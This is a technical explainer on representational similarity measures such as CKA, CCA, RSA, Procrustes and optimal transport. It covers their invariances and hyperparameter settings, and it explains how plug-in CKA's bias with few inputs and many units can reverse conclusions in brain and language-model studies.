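# Hyperparameter Sensitivity of Representational Similarity and Distance Measures

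## What the measures compute and which settings they have

A representational similarity measure is a formula that compares the responses of two systems to the same inputs and returns one number for how similar the responses are. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two layers of one network, two brain regions, or a network and a brain. Machine learning researchers use the number to track how a layer changes during training, or to check whether networks of different sizes develop similar internal activity. Neuroscientists use it to judge which network best matches a given area of visual cortex. There is no standard formula. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty, and many of them leave choices to the user. Hyperparameter sensitivity is the degree to which the score, or a conclusion drawn from it, depends on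 those choices.

These measures compare only the internal activity of networks. Two networks can give the same answers on a whole test set and still differ considerably inside, so a low similarity score does not mean that they behave differently.

### The representation matrix

The starting point is always a pair of representation matrices. A representation matrix is a table of activations with one row per input (an image, a sentence, some other stimulus) and one column per unit. A unit is an artificial neuron or, in a brain, a recorded neuron, an electrode or a voxel, the small cube of tissue that a brain scanner resolves. The number of inputs is n and the number of units is p, also called the width. Here is a network A with n = 4 and p = 2:

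| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | −1 |
| car | −2 | 1 |
| truck | −2 | −1 |

Unit 1 strongly separates the animals from the vehicles, and unit 2 more weakly separates the cat and car from the dog and truck. Each column has a mean of zero, so the columns need no centering later.

Network B is the same as A except that its two units are in the opposite order. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives exactly zero, as if the networks had nothing in common. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use this kind of example to explain why direct subtraction fails. The inputs correspond across networks, but the numbering of the units is arbitrary. If the networks have different widths, their tables cannot be subtracted at all.

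Reordering the units does not always make two networks match. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained two small networks on the same toy regression task from different random starting weights. When plotted over the inputs, the most active units of one network looked nothing like those of the other, but certain weighted sums of units matched almost perfectly, up to a sign. The two networks held nearly the same information but distributed it differently across their units.

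So every measure comes with a decision about which differences should not count. A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying that transformation to either matrix leaves the score where it was. The transformations that matter here are:

- permutation, which reorders the units;
- rotation, which multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal Q (QᵀQ = I) and keeps all distances between inputs (reflections count too);
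- isotropic scaling, which multiplies every entry by the same positive number;
- any invertible linear map, which can also stretch some directions more than others;
- a shift, which adds a constant to each unit.

Permutations are a special case of rotations, and rotations are a special case of invertible linear maps. A measure that is invariant to one of these classes is therefore also invariant to any narrower class.

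### Correlating directions: CCA and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the mean of these correlations:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{1}{\min(p_X,p_Y)}\sum_i \rho_i,\qquad \rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i).$$

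A score of 1 means that a linear map turns one representation into the other or, if their widths differ, turns the wider one into the narrower. The search covers all weights, so applying an invertible linear map to either representation doesn't change the score. Shifting a representation doesn't change it either.

Researchers disagree about whether this invariance is desirable. Raghu and colleagues argued for it because the next linear layer of a network could undo any such map without changing the output. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues against it because scale matters in training. Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first, and networks from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which the responses vary most). The paper also proves that once the width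 reaches the number of inputs, n, a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every representation of full rank. If X has rank n, its columns can be combined to produce any pattern of n responses. The same is true of every other matrix of rank n, so the measure cannot distinguish between them.

CCA has a second weakness. It reacts strongly to small perturbations when some directions carry far less variance than others, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes. SVCCA, or singular vector CCA, is Raghu and colleagues' remedy. It reduces each matrix to its leading principal components, enough to explain a fixed share of the variance (99% by default), and then runs CCA on what remains:

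$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\bar\rho(\tilde X,\tilde Y),$$

where the tilde marks the reduced matrices. The reasoning is that the discarded directions are mostly noise. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, 25 directions chosen with SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units of a layer.

SVCCA is invariant to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift) only if the retained subspace stays the same, as Kornblith and colleagues note. Stretching a direction changes its share of the variance, which can move it across the cut-off, so Raghu and colleagues' broader claim of invariance to affine maps is too strong. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists SVCCA as invariant to rotation, isotropic scaling and shifts.

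### Comparing pairs of inputs: CKA, RSA and nearest neighbours

Another way to avoid the numbering problem is to measure how similar the responses to each pair of inputs are within each system, and then compare these similarities, rather than the units, across systems. With n inputs, each system gives an n by n similarity matrix, regardless of how many units it has.

The simplest record is the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, which contains the inner product of the responses to each pair of inputs. In network A, the entry for cat and dog is 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3, and the entry for cat and truck is −5. Network B has the same Gram matrix.

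Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two Gram matrices by way of the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which statisticians first proposed as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With K = XXᵀ, L = YYᵀ and the centering matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n, which subtracts each unit's mean,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

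HSIC multiplies the two centered Gram matrices entry by entry and adds up. Dividing by the square root turns the sum into the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 0 to 1. For centered data the same number comes out of a comparison of units, since tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²: summing over pairs of inputs and summing the squared inner products over pairs of units give one total. Linear CKA is invariant to rotation, isotropic scaling and shifts, but not to other linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues made the relation to CCA explicit. Both CKA and the mean squared canonical correlation add up squared overlaps between the principal directions of X and those of Y. CKA weights each overlap by the variance along both directions, and CCA weights them all equally. (A ridge penalty κ, a constant added to the eigenvalues, yields a family of measures in between.)

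Linear CKA in this form has no setting to tune, but the RBF version has a bandwidth σ. It replaces the inner product with exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), where xᵢ is the response to input i and σ controls how much small distances count relative to large ones. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which also keeps the measure invariant to scaling. With a fixed σ, it would lose that invariance.

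Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in 2008. It needs two functions: an inner one, which gives the dissimilarity of the responses to two inputs, and an outer one, which compares the resulting tables:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=s_{\mathrm{out}}\big(v(D_X),\,v(D_Y)\big).$$

Here D is the n-by-n table of dissimilarities and v lists the entries below its diagonal. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) names three popular options for the inner function: one minus the Pearson correlation across units, the Euclidean distance, and the Mahalanobis distance, which is Euclidean distance after a rescaling that evens out the noise. It recommends a rank correlation for the outer function because a brain scanner may distort distances nonlinearly, and a rank correlation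 assumes only that a model gets the order of the dissimilarities right.

The invariances of RSA depend on the inner function. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compute RSA with correlation distance and incorrectly call it invariant to orthogonal transformations. RSA with Euclidean distance has this invariance, but correlation distance first subtracts each input's mean across units, and a rotation changes that mean. Klabunde and colleagues correctly mark the invariance as dependent on the function.

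Mutual nearest neighbours throws away more of the table. For each input one finds the k other inputs with the most similar responses in X, does the same in Y, and counts the overlap:

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k},$$

where S(i) is the set of k neighbours of input i. This is the measure that Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used to argue that large models converge. It is invariant to rotation and isotropic scaling under either cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, but to shifts only under Euclidean distance. A close relative in the survey, Jaccard similarity, divides by the size of the union instead of by k. If two sets of ten share five members, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.33. Huh and colleagues' formula divides by k, while their own summary table describes the measure as intersection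 over union, so a reader who reimplements it from the table will get lower numbers.

### Aligning the units: Procrustes and optimal transport

The remaining measures do compare the matrices directly, after finding the best way to line them up. The orthogonal Procrustes distance allows any rotation:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}.$$

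The subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the star means the sum of singular values. The distance d is what remains after rotating Y to fit X as closely as possible. Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that the second expression also works for unequal widths. Alternatively, one can pad the narrower matrix with zeros or reduce both matrices to the same width by principal components. Procrustes distance by itself is invariant only to rotation. During preprocessing, centering each column adds invariance to shifts, and dividing each matrix by its norm adds invariance to scaling.

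Unlike the usual scores from CCA, CKA and RSA, Procrustes distance is a metric. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Clustering methods often rely on this property. Williams and colleagues place Procrustes distance in a family of distances with a parameter α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the distance is invariant only to rotations and shifts. Setting α = 0 fully whitens the data first, which makes the distance invariant to every invertible linear map, as in CCA.

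Optimal transport goes the other way and allows less than a rotation. Khosla and Williams wanted a measure that depends on the tuning of single units, meaning the pattern of each unit's responses over the inputs. With equal widths one can look for the best one-to-one pairing. For unequal widths they let a unit split its weight among several partners:

$$d_{\mathrm{OT}}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert x_{\cdot i}-y_{\cdot j}\rVert^2}.$$

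Here x with subscript ·i is column i of X, and P is a table of nonnegative weights whose rows each sum to 1/p_X and whose columns each sum to 1/p_Y. Khosla and Williams compare the units to warehouses: each unit of X holds an equal share of some material, each unit of Y must receive an equal share, and the squared distance between two units is the cost of carrying material from one to the other. The plan with the lowest total cost gives the distance. Reordering the units does not change the distance, but a rotation does. A companion score replaces the squared distance with the correlation between the two units and maximizes the total instead of minimizing it, which gives an average correlation between matched units.

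The transport cost is also a setting. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) lists squared Euclidean distance and correlation distance among the options, and extends the matching from units to whole layers. Another setting, the entropic weight ε, controls how strongly the method favors plans that spread the material over many partners. Khosla and Williams mentioned this entropic variant but left it to later work.

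### The measures on one example

Network A can be compared with three altered copies of itself: B, with the units swapped; C, rotated by 45 degrees; and D, with unit 1 scaled to a quarter of its original size. The scores can be calculated by hand from the formulas.

| Measure and setting | A and B (swapped) | A and C (rotated) | A and D (unit 1 shrunk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
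| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 75% of variance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RSA, correlation distance, rank correlation | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after centering and scaling (0 = identical) | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
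| Optimal transport, matched correlation | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The last column shows how much a setting can change the score. Unit 1 carries 80% of the variance in A, while unit 2 carries 80% in D. With a 75% cut-off, SVCCA therefore keeps only unit 1 of A and unit 2 of D, which are uncorrelated, and the score falls from 1 to 0. The nearest-neighbour score changes just as abruptly. The cat's closest neighbour is the dog in A and the car in D, so there is no overlap with k = 1. With k = 2 the overlap is complete, because the cat's two closest neighbours are the dog and the car in both networks.

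An example with four inputs and two units is extreme. Correlation distance removes one of the p directions, which is half of them with two units but should matter much less with hundreds. But the measures also give different results on real networks. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models and computed how well each measure separates model families, using the difference between average within-family and between-family similarity divided by their spread. RSA reached 3.95, linear CKA 3.91 and optimal transport matching 3.59, while prediction by an unrestricted linear map separated the families less well.

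### Three kinds of choice

The factors that can change a score can be grouped by where they enter the computation. *Settings of the measure* are parameters inside the formula: the ridge penalty κ, the entropic weight ε, the bandwidth σ, the neighbourhood size k, the share of variance kept, and the dissimilarity function in RSA. *Properties of the sample* are n, p and which inputs the experimenter used. *Steps around the measure* are operations applied to the data before the formula or to the scores after it, such as centering, scaling, and searching over layers for the best match.

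A single published score can involve all of these. To compare language models with vision models, Huh and colleagues set k = 10 (a setting) and used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia (the sample). Outside the measure itself, they averaged each text's activations over its tokens, truncated activations above the 95th percentile, scaled each response to unit length, computed the score for pairs of layers, and reported the maximum.

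The line between preprocessing and the measure itself is sometimes unclear. A convolutional layer responds at every position of an image, and Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to flatten these responses into a matrix. Treating each position as another input gives many rows and few columns, while treating each position as another set of units gives few rows and many columns. This choice is part of preprocessing, but it changes both the number of rows, n, and the number of columns, p.

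Every measure depends on n, p and the inputs, and a search over layers can follow any measure. The table below therefore leaves these out and lists only the other settings.

| Measure | Score unchanged by | Settings of the measure | Usual steps around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map, shift | mean of plain or squared correlations; κ in the ridge version | centering |
| SVCCA | rotation, isotropic scaling, shift | share of variance kept | centering |
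| Linear CKA | rotation, isotropic scaling, shift | none in the basic form | centering |
| RBF CKA | rotation, shift; scaling if σ follows the median distance | σ | centering of the kernel matrix |
| RSA | permutation; the rest depends on the dissimilarity | dissimilarity; correlation between tables | noise whitening, for the Mahalanobis distance |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | rotation, isotropic scaling; shift with Euclidean distance | k; distance or similarity | scaling of each response, truncation of outliers |
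| Procrustes distance | rotation; shift and scaling after preprocessing | none in the basic form; α in the whitened version | centering, scaling, padding for unequal widths |
| Optimal transport matching | permutation; shift and scaling after preprocessing | ε; cost function | centering, scaling |

A measure's name does not fully specify how it is computed or reported. Wu and colleagues compare their RSA tables using Pearson correlation, whereas the neuroscience toolbox recommends rank correlation. They also report Procrustes as an average correlation on held-out data, so higher values mean greater similarity. Benchmarks that test many measures side by side, such as *ReSi* (2024), have to fix all such defaults in advance.

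### Estimand, estimator and reversal

Suppose a laboratory records 100 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex while the animal looks at 500 photographs, and computes CKA with a layer of a network. The laboratory hardly cares about those particular neurons and photographs. It wants to know how the whole area compares with the layer over natural images in general. The quantity one wants is the *estimand*; the recipe that produces a number from the available sample is the *estimator*. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, put it this way: the measured matrices are samples of a larger matrix that nobody observes. For CKA the estimand replaces sums over the sample by an average over all possible pairs of inputs x and x′,

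$$\mathcal H_{XY}=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\big[k_X(x,x')\,k_Y(x,x')\big],\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathcal H_{XY}}{\sqrt{\mathcal H_{XX}\,\mathcal H_{YY}}},$$

where each k is the centered inner product over the full population of units.

*Bias* is the difference between the estimator's average over many repeated samples and the estimand. *Variance* is how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Plug-in CKA applies the CKA formula given earlier directly to the sample. It is biased, partly because its sums include terms that pair an input with itself. Debiased CKA corrects for the bias from having finitely many inputs, and unit-corrected CKA also corrects for missing units. Neither is perfectly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates need not be unbiased.

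Sampling is not a problem if the aim is to compare two layers on exactly these 500 photographs and every unit can be read out, because plug-in CKA is then the quantity of interest. The estimand needs more thought for other measures, such as mutual nearest neighbours. Ten neighbours are roughly the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 10% of 100, so increasing n with k fixed changes what the measure estimates as well as how precisely it does so.

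Most papers' conclusions depend on which of two scores is higher, so a shift in the score would be harmless if it were the same for all comparisons. A *reversal* is a change of setting that flips that order, or that decides whether an effect appears at all. For example, suppose two networks have true similarities of 0.50 and 0.45 to a brain area. If the estimator adds 0.02 to the first and 0.10 to the second, perhaps because the second network is much wider, the published scores are 0.52 and 0.55, and the less similar network scores higher. Variance can produce the same mistake, but a new sample will often give a different order. This kind of bias recurs in every new sample of the same size, so a replication that copies the original design will tend to repeat the error.

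## Few inputs and many units: how unrelated data come to look similar

Plug-in CKA's bias can reverse a ranking because it varies with the number of inputs and units in each comparison. Two tables of independent random numbers should score zero. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two such tables with 200 inputs and 8,192 units each, a realistic size for an experiment on language models, and found a plug-in CKA of 0.976 between them.

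### Comparing an input with itself

Unrelated data look similar here because of the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Suppose X has p₁ units, Y has p₂, and every entry is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An off-diagonal entry of K = XXᵀ is a sum of p₁ products of unrelated numbers. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the entry averages zero and has a typical size of √p₁. A diagonal entry pairs an input with itself, so it is a sum of p₁ squares, which cannot cancel and add up to about p₁. With 8,192 units, the diagonal entries are near 8,192 and the others are typically around 90 in size. The same holds for L = YYᵀ, with p₂ in place of p₁.

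HSIC sums entry-by-entry products. For unrelated data, the off-diagonal products have random signs and average zero, as they should. The n diagonal products are all positive and about p₁p₂ each, so the sum is about np₁p₂.

The denominator of CKA compares each matrix with itself. For K this gives n squared diagonal entries of about p₁² and roughly n² squared off-diagonal entries averaging p₁. Putting the pieces together,

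$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{n\,p_1p_2}{\sqrt{(np_1^2+n^2p_1)(np_2^2+n^2p_2)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p_1)(1+n/p_2)}}.$$

The table applies this approximation to several sizes.

| Inputs n | Units p₁ | Units p₂ | Plug-in CKA for independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 250,000 | 0.71 |
| 1,024 | 102,400 | 102,400 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.98 |
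| 25,000 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.05 |

The score approaches 1 only when both matrices have far more units than inputs. With n and p₁ both at 1,024, it cannot exceed 0.71 however large p₂ becomes. Adding inputs reduces the bias, but lowering it to 0.05 with two equally wide matrices requires n to be 19 times p, or about 19,500 inputs for 1,024 units.

*Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) gives the bias of the usual HSIC estimator as order 1/n for kernels whose values are at most 1, so the bias shrinks as the number of inputs n grows. For independent data, however, the linear CKA score depends on n/p, the ratio of inputs to units. If both matrices have ten times as many units as inputs, the score is about 0.91 whether n is 100 or 10,000.

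Statisticians encountered this problem long before CKA became popular in machine learning, with the RV coefficient, a measure from the 1970s that is identical to linear CKA. According to *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* (Yao, Zhang and Zou, 2020), Age Smilde and colleagues found high RV values in almost every comparison in a gene-expression study, where each sample had thousands of measurements. In 2008 Smilde's group published the approximation above, with n + 1 in place of n, and proposed a modified coefficient that leaves out the diagonal.

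### Correlated units lower the baseline

Units in real networks and brains are correlated, so using the number of units p in the approximation overstates the bias. The participation ratio is used instead. It is the squared sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and it equals p if all p directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. A layer of 2,000 units with a participation ratio of 20 therefore has about the same bias as 20 independent units.

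For a given pair of matrices one can calculate the baseline exactly. Shuffle the rows of Y at random, so that each input in X meets the response to some other input in Y. Over all possible shuffles, the average plug-in CKA is

$$\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}_{\text{shuffled}}=\frac{\sqrt{d_X\,d_Y}}{n-1},$$

where d_X and d_Y are the participation ratios of the two centered sample matrices. With 720 inputs the average is 0.03 if both ratios are 20, and 0.28 if both are 200. Neither ratio can exceed n − 1, and when both reach that limit every shuffle scores 1.

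Anything that spreads a representation's variance over more directions therefore raises the baseline. Adding noise does this, so a noisier recording can get a higher plug-in score than a clean one.

### The debiased estimator

Setting the diagonal to zero after the usual centering does not fully solve the problem, because centering subtracts row means that include the diagonal entries and so spreads part of the diagonal over the whole matrix. With 200 inputs and 8,192 units, unrelated data would still score about 0.17. *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007) gives an estimator of HSIC that removes the self-comparisons before centering and adjusts the sums accordingly.

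Its logic is easiest to see from HSIC for the whole population of inputs, which is a combination of three averages:

$$\mathbb E[k(x,x')\,l(x,x')]\;-\;2\,\mathbb E[k(x,x')\,l(x,x'')]\;+\;\mathbb E[k(x,x')]\;\mathbb E[l(x,x')].$$

Here k and l are the uncentered similarities in the two systems, and x, x′ and x″ are independent inputs. The first average uses the same pair of inputs in both systems, the second uses pairs that share one input, and the third uses two unrelated pairs. Including the last two averages has the same effect as centering the similarities.

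To estimate these averages without ever pairing an input with itself, write K̃ and L̃ for the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal and compute three sums: a = tr(K̃L̃), b = 1ᵀK̃L̃1 and c = (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1). The sum a covers the same pair in both systems. The sum b covers pairs with a common input but also includes the cases in which both inputs coincide, so the wanted part is b − a. The sum c covers every combination of pairs, and removing the overlaps leaves c − 4b + 2a. Dividing each result by its number of terms, and combining them with weights 1, −2 and 1, gives

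$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[a-\frac{2b}{n-2}+\frac{c}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

The calculation needs at least four inputs because the third average involves two pairs that share no input. Debiased CKA is the ordinary CKA formula with this estimator in all three places. On Tang and colleagues' random tables, debiasing lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

An equivalent method is to adjust the matrices themselves. After zeroing the diagonal, one subtracts from each off-diagonal entry its row sum and column sum, each divided by n − 2, and adds the grand total divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Debiased CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two adjusted matrices, so it lies between −1 and 1.

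Network A and network D from the earlier example, in which D is A with unit 1 shrunk to a quarter, show the steps on four inputs:

| Pairs of inputs | A, raw | A, adjusted | D, raw | D, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog, car–truck | 3 | 4.67 | −0.75 | −0.33 |
| cat–car, dog–truck | −3 | −1.33 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| cat–truck, dog–car | −5 | −3.33 | −1.25 | −0.83 |

Multiplying the adjusted columns entry by entry and summing the products gives −0.33. The squared entries sum to 34.67 for A and 2.17 for D, so the debiased score is −0.33/√(34.67 × 2.17), or −0.04. Plug-in CKA for the same pair was 0.47. Four inputs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they provide no evidence that A and D are similar for animals and vehicles in general.

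Any estimator of HSIC that is right on average for unrelated data must sometimes give negative scores, because an estimator that never falls below zero can average zero only if it is zero every time. The entry-by-entry product of two centered Gram matrices cannot sum to less than zero, since neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, so using that sum as the estimator biases scores for unrelated data upward. Rounding negative scores up to zero before averaging them puts some of this bias back.

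Debiased CKA is still somewhat biased because it is a ratio. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator can remove this bias completely when the units are also a sample. Their proof compares two systems. In one, every unit responds identically. In the other, each unit gives that same response with probability q and a second, unrelated response otherwise. The true CKA is then q/√(2q² − 2q + 1). With a fixed number of sampled units, the average of any estimator is a polynomial in q, and no polynomial equals that expression over a range of q. Missing units also cause a separate bias, which debiased CKA does not correct. The squared distance between the centered Gram matrices, which involves no division, does have an unbiased estimator.

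### Computing CKA in minibatches

Comparing every pair of layers in a large network on a full test set means holding all the activations in memory. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, avoided this by splitting the inputs into minibatches and adding up the HSIC values before dividing:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_b,K_b)\;\sum_b \mathrm{HSIC}_u(L_b,L_b)}}.$$

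The subscript b marks the Gram matrices of batch b. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times, sampling without replacement within each pass.

Averaging over batches works only with the debiased estimator. With 256 inputs and a convolutional layer of 16,384 activations, plug-in CKA gives about 0.98 for independent data, and averaging over many batches would make that number more stable but no lower. The debiased HSIC is an average over groups of four distinct inputs, and a random split gives every such group the same chance of landing in one batch. The expected value of the average over batches is therefore the full-data value, and batch size affects only how much the estimate fluctuates. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average converges to the full-data value as the number of random splits grows.

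The choice mattered because they were comparing residual networks (image classifiers with connections that skip over layers) of different widths and depths, and plug-in CKA on small batches can rise with width even if the networks have learned nothing in common.

### Brain recordings with shuffled and random controls

The bias is worst when there are few inputs and many measurements, as is usually the case in brain studies. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested how much the bias affects the conclusions of such studies. They also note that several earlier studies used CKA to measure or increase the similarity between networks and brains without specifying that they used the debiased version.

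Their first test used only random numbers. They kept one matrix at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units and widened the other from 10 units to 250,000. Plug-in CKA rose steadily, while debiased CKA and Smilde's modified RV coefficient stayed at zero. For this design, the approximation predicts that plug-in CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.71. The paper also states more generally that random data can drive plug-in CKA to its maximum, but this requires both matrices to be wide.

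The second test used THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. Three people viewed pictures from 720 object classes during functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood flow in each voxel. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854 classes, and Murphy and colleagues used three of the four participants. They compared the fMRI and MEG data with the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18, a common residual network, and CORnet-S, whose blocks mimic the stages of the visual system. They computed network activations for one photograph per class, so n was the number of classes.

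Each comparison had three versions. The original version kept the rows matched, so the brain's response to a photograph was paired with the network's response to the same class. The shuffled version permuted the rows of the brain data. The random version replaced the brain data with a table of the same size filled with normally distributed numbers.

Plug-in CKA gave high scores between both networks and the random tables. The shuffled brain data also scored well above zero. Scores with the original order were slightly higher for fMRI responses from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and no higher for the 39 MEG sensors at the back of the head. Debiased CKA was zero for both random and shuffled data. With the original order, it was small but positive for fMRI and zero for MEG.

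Several apparent findings vanished with the bias:

- The MEG recordings no longer resembled either network. With plug-in CKA they had seemed to, but shuffled rows scored just as high.
- The left parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, lost its apparent similarity to ResNet18. Its original and shuffled plug-in scores had been nearly identical.
- V1 no longer seemed to match later layers best. Its plug-in score rose with depth in both networks, but it did so for shuffled data too. Debiased CKA showed the pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later ones.

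Debiasing reverses which layers match V1 best, and a further check supports the debiased result. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the rows, the scores between V1 and the first three layers of ResNet18 fell gradually, while the scores for the left place area did not change.

The size of a brain region can similarly distort its score. V1 had 997 voxels on average across the three participants, and the left fusiform face area had 112. If both regions contained only independent noise, the approximation for 720 inputs would give V1 about twice the score of the face area, whatever the network layer. A ranking of regions by plug-in CKA can therefore partly reflect their sizes.

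Murphy and colleagues were puzzled that shuffled brain data scored lower than random numbers. They suggest that plug-in CKA is partly sensitive to a general structure in neural data, such as a typical fMRI response to looking at pictures. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of data have different participation ratios. Independent noise in a table the size of V1's has a sample participation ratio of about 420, while correlated voxels have a much smaller one. Against a layer with a ratio of 30, the noise would score 0.16, but shuffled voxels with a ratio of 30 would score only 0.04. This explanation also fits their result that giving the random numbers each voxel's mean and standard deviation made no difference. The simulated voxels were still independent, so the variance remained spread over many directions.

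The shuffled control is therefore a better baseline than a random table. Shuffling breaks the match between inputs but keeps the eigenvalues, whereas a random table generally has a different participation ratio from the data it replaces. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the shuffled scores to build a correction for any measure, and for CKA the result closely matches the debiased estimator. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses shuffling to check the debiased estimator. With 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 units, the shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054.

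Debiased CKA gives no evidence of a match in the MEG recordings, but this doesn't rule one out. Murphy and colleagues preprocessed the recordings in only one, fairly simple way, and expect that cleaner signals or more data would make a similarity easier to detect. The positive fMRI results also need caution, because the values were small and came from three people.

### Language models: noise, fingerprints and training losses

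In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026), the outcome of a control experiment depends on the estimator. The researchers wanted to find the best way to summarize a language model's internal activity while it writes. They gave Qwen3-14B captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images and had it imagine each scene in 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared its final-layer activations with those of DINOv2, a vision model that had seen the images. Averaging the activations over all generated tokens gave a debiased CKA of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token and 0.18 for an average over the prompt tokens.

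Averaging might raise the score simply by reducing noise. To test this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged activations 100 times and recomputed the score. With debiased CKA and the correct pairing of captions and images, the clean average scored higher than the noisy versions. The advantage disappeared when the pairs were shuffled, so noise reduction helps only when the captions and images really correspond.

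Wang and colleagues report that plug-in CKA did the opposite, rising when they added noise or shuffled the pairs. The participation ratio predicts the rise with noise. Shuffling alone doesn't change that ratio, so the rise with shuffled pairs presumably comes from the noise as well. A researcher relying on plug-in CKA could have concluded that noisier activations match the images better. The main finding does not depend on debiased CKA alone, since the average over generated tokens also scored higher than the best single token with mutual nearest neighbours (0.15 versus 0.09, k = 10).

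Correcting the bias does not always bring a high score down very far. Tang and colleagues studied model fingerprinting, which tries to detect whether one language model derives from another. An existing method called REEF does this with plug-in CKA on 200 inputs and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. Tang and colleagues applied it to 14 models, a base version and an instruction-tuned version from each of seven families:

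| Pairs of models | Plug-in CKA, average | Debiased CKA, average |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Different families | 0.718 | 0.646 |

Debiasing widened the gap between the two groups from 0.125 to 0.155, but the groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b, a model from another family, and only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. Debiasing had removed nearly all of the score for random tables of comparable size. Most of the similarity between these language models therefore comes from something other than the diagonal, and the random-number test greatly overstates how much of a real score is bias.

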